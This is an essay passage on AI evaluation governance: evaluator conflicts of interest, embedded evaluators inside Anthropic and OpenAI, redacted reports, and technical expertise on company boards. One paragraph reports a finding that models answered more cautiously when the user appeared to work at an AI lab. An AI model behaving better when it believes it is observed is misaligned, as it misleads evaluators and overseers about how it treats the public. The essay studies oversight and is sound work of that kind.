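People who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares. If an evaluator holds $2 million of stock in the company she is auditing, a damning report that reduced the stock's value by 10% would cost her $200,000, more than a year's pay at most public bodies. Shares in a rival could bias her in the other direction. Anthropic's condition that evaluators hold no equity deals with her current shares, but not with the bias that could come from a job she hopes to get next year.

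Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the current arrangements, thinks the problem extends beyond individuals. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links among AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff who move between all three. The co-founder of one member organisation, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity in the same network. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own policy on conflicts of interest. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts.

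Bak-Coleman's diagrams show connections, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding because of them, and METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But he is writing about legitimacy as much as influence, and an overseer that has to defend a decision in public has to consider both. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is more useful to someone drafting a rule. It argues that the forum's standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't remove evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model.

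Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. American accounting already has a cooling-off rule. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. A year's wait would be a bigger drawback in AI because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and after two years an evaluator might be independent but have lost much of their expertise.

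An overseer can reduce this trade-off by dividing the work. Someone who left an AI company three months ago could help design a test or explain how the company stores its logs, while people without such ties score the results and sign the opinion. The signatories must still be able to tell when the recent employee is protecting former colleagues, so this arrangement reduces the need for independent experts but doesn't remove it.

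Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Read strictly, the ban on financial ties would rule out Accenture, which Anthropic will pay. Assigning evaluators is a better idea than banning financial ties, but the raters need to know which evaluators are good. Scores on tests with known answers would be a sounder basis for the ratings than reputation.

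### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI developers should slow down and that outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access could verify that they were doing so. These evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

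Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a technical reason for the idea. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company uses a model internally and whether its monitors cover everything. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound.

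Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work under these terms. Six of them received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), although it had a veto over METR's earlier review of misalignment risks. It can still require METR to remove sensitive information, but Amodei has said it could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of AI research there, but used free tokens.

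On 27 November, the chair of the UK House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the material redacted from METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Like Goldman's listener with her eyes shut, the legislators would find it hard to judge the work for themselves.

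Chiodo called Amodei's proposal "extremely naive". He told Krywko that auditors who have a desk in the building and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both objected to the redactions. Chiodo thought a company that reserved the right to withhold material in its first proposal had already lost on safety. Edwards expected political and commercial considerations to determine what was withheld.

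Amodei's banking precedent partly supports their first objection. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that its staff inside the banks had become too deferential. But Chiodo's own view that auditors mainly need access to people is also a good argument for embedding, because people tell colleagues in the next room things they would never put in a document. Overseers can limit the friendships without giving up the access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, moves its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators could move every six months and report to a second team that never meets the company's staff.

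The analogy's larger weakness is that bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The table compares METR's position with those of bank supervisors and Boeing's delegates.

| | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Supervisors inside US banks | METR staff inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs them | Boeing | The regulator | METR |
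| Who can end their access | Boeing or the FAA | The regulator | Anthropic |
| What they can do about a problem | Withhold approval | Recommend action that the regulator can enforce | Publish their findings, with redactions |

METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's delegates were, but they have less power. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove much of the difference between METR's staff and bank supervisors.

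Embedding may also affect the models' behaviour. Krywko reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who works through a staff account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

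Other companies have not gone as far. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Access also does not help an evaluator who would not recognise a problem. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

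### Accountants on audit committees

A company's board receives the evaluators' findings, and American corporate law has already tried to put expertise on boards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies disclose whether their audit committees included a financial expert, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to define the term. Its first proposal focused on experience in accounting and auditing. After companies objected that too few people would qualify, the final rule of 2003 also accepted people who had supervised accountants or assessed companies' finances, so a former chief executive could qualify. Companies may also go without an expert if they explain why.

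The broad definition let researchers compare accountants with people with general business experience. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the rule took effect. In the three days around the announcement of the appointment, share prices rose on average if the new member had accounting expertise, but not if the member's financial expertise came from other business experience. The rise appeared only at companies whose governance was already relatively strong.

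A share price reflects what investors expected from a director but doesn't show whether the director found any mistakes, so later researchers looked at the accounts themselves. Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi reported in 2010 that the estimates in companies' accounts were more reliable when the audit committee included accounting experts. Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues found in 2014 that accounting experts who also knew the company's industry did better than those who knew only accounting. In the same year, Badolato, Donelson and Ege found less earnings manipulation where committees had both financial expertise and high status relative to management, while expertise without status did not have the same effect.

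All these studies compare companies that chose their own directors, so they can't prove that the accountants caused the improvement. A company that wants honest accounts may be more likely to appoint an accountant. There are also exceptions, such as Enron, where the chairman of the audit committee was an emeritus professor of accounting and former dean of Stanford's business school. Still, the results fairly consistently favour specialist knowledge. At an AI company, the accountant's counterpart is someone who has evaluated models, and the former chief executive's is someone who once had an AI department reporting to them.

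### Directors who claim to know AI

About one in five S&P 500 companies had at least one director with AI expertise in 2024, according to the advisory firm ISS-Corporate. No SEC rule defines AI expertise, so the term can cover both a researcher who has trained models and an executive who has bought a customer service chatbot. A nominating committee can learn more by asking candidates what they have built or tested themselves, and when they last did so. It could also ask working evaluators to question them, as a regulator would question job applicants.

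In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose which directors had expertise in cybersecurity. It dropped the idea in 2023, after critics persuaded it that managers handle most cybersecurity work and that directors with broad experience of risk can oversee them. That is reasonable for a company that only uses computers, but the audit committee studies give some reason to expect general experience to be less useful at a company whose main danger is technical.

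Leading AI companies' own safety bodies differ considerably in expertise and power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent committee of the board in September 2024, with authority to delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has researched ways to get past models' safeguards, so he has contributory expertise in part of what he oversees. The other members at the time were a technology executive, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and a lawyer.

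Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees own no shares. It has lost members to conflicts of interest. Jason Matheny, one of the five original trustees, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, left four months later for the US government's AI safety institute. The trust probably lost its deepest technical knowledge when he went. Google DeepMind has had an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg, who understands the models. However, the council's members are managers overseeing their own company's work.

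Technical knowledge on a board is of limited use if management does not pass on the facts. Helen Toner, who was a director of OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the board learned of the release from Twitter. A year later the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, whose technical expertise was well established, was one of the directors who voted for the dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

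One knowledgeable director can still change the questions a board asks. If managers report that open discussion of shortcuts has fallen by 61%, she can ask whether the shortcuts themselves became less common. She can tell the other directors which assumption a safety case depends on, and insist that the board meet the auditors without managers present. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive full audit reports even when the public sees a redacted version, which is useful if a director can understand them. She can also have her objections recorded in the minutes, where a regulator or court may later find them.

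A board's only safety expert can't check the company's evidence in the few days a month that a directorship usually takes, and she can't ask about a test that nobody has mentioned to her. Her knowledge will cover one or two specialties and will go out of date while she serves. The other directors can outvote her. They may also stop thinking about safety because they assume she is dealing with it, in which case the whole board adopts any mistake she makes. To reduce that risk, a board could give her a budget to hire evaluators who report to the directors instead of the chief executive, and appoint a second expert from a different specialty who is willing to disagree with her.
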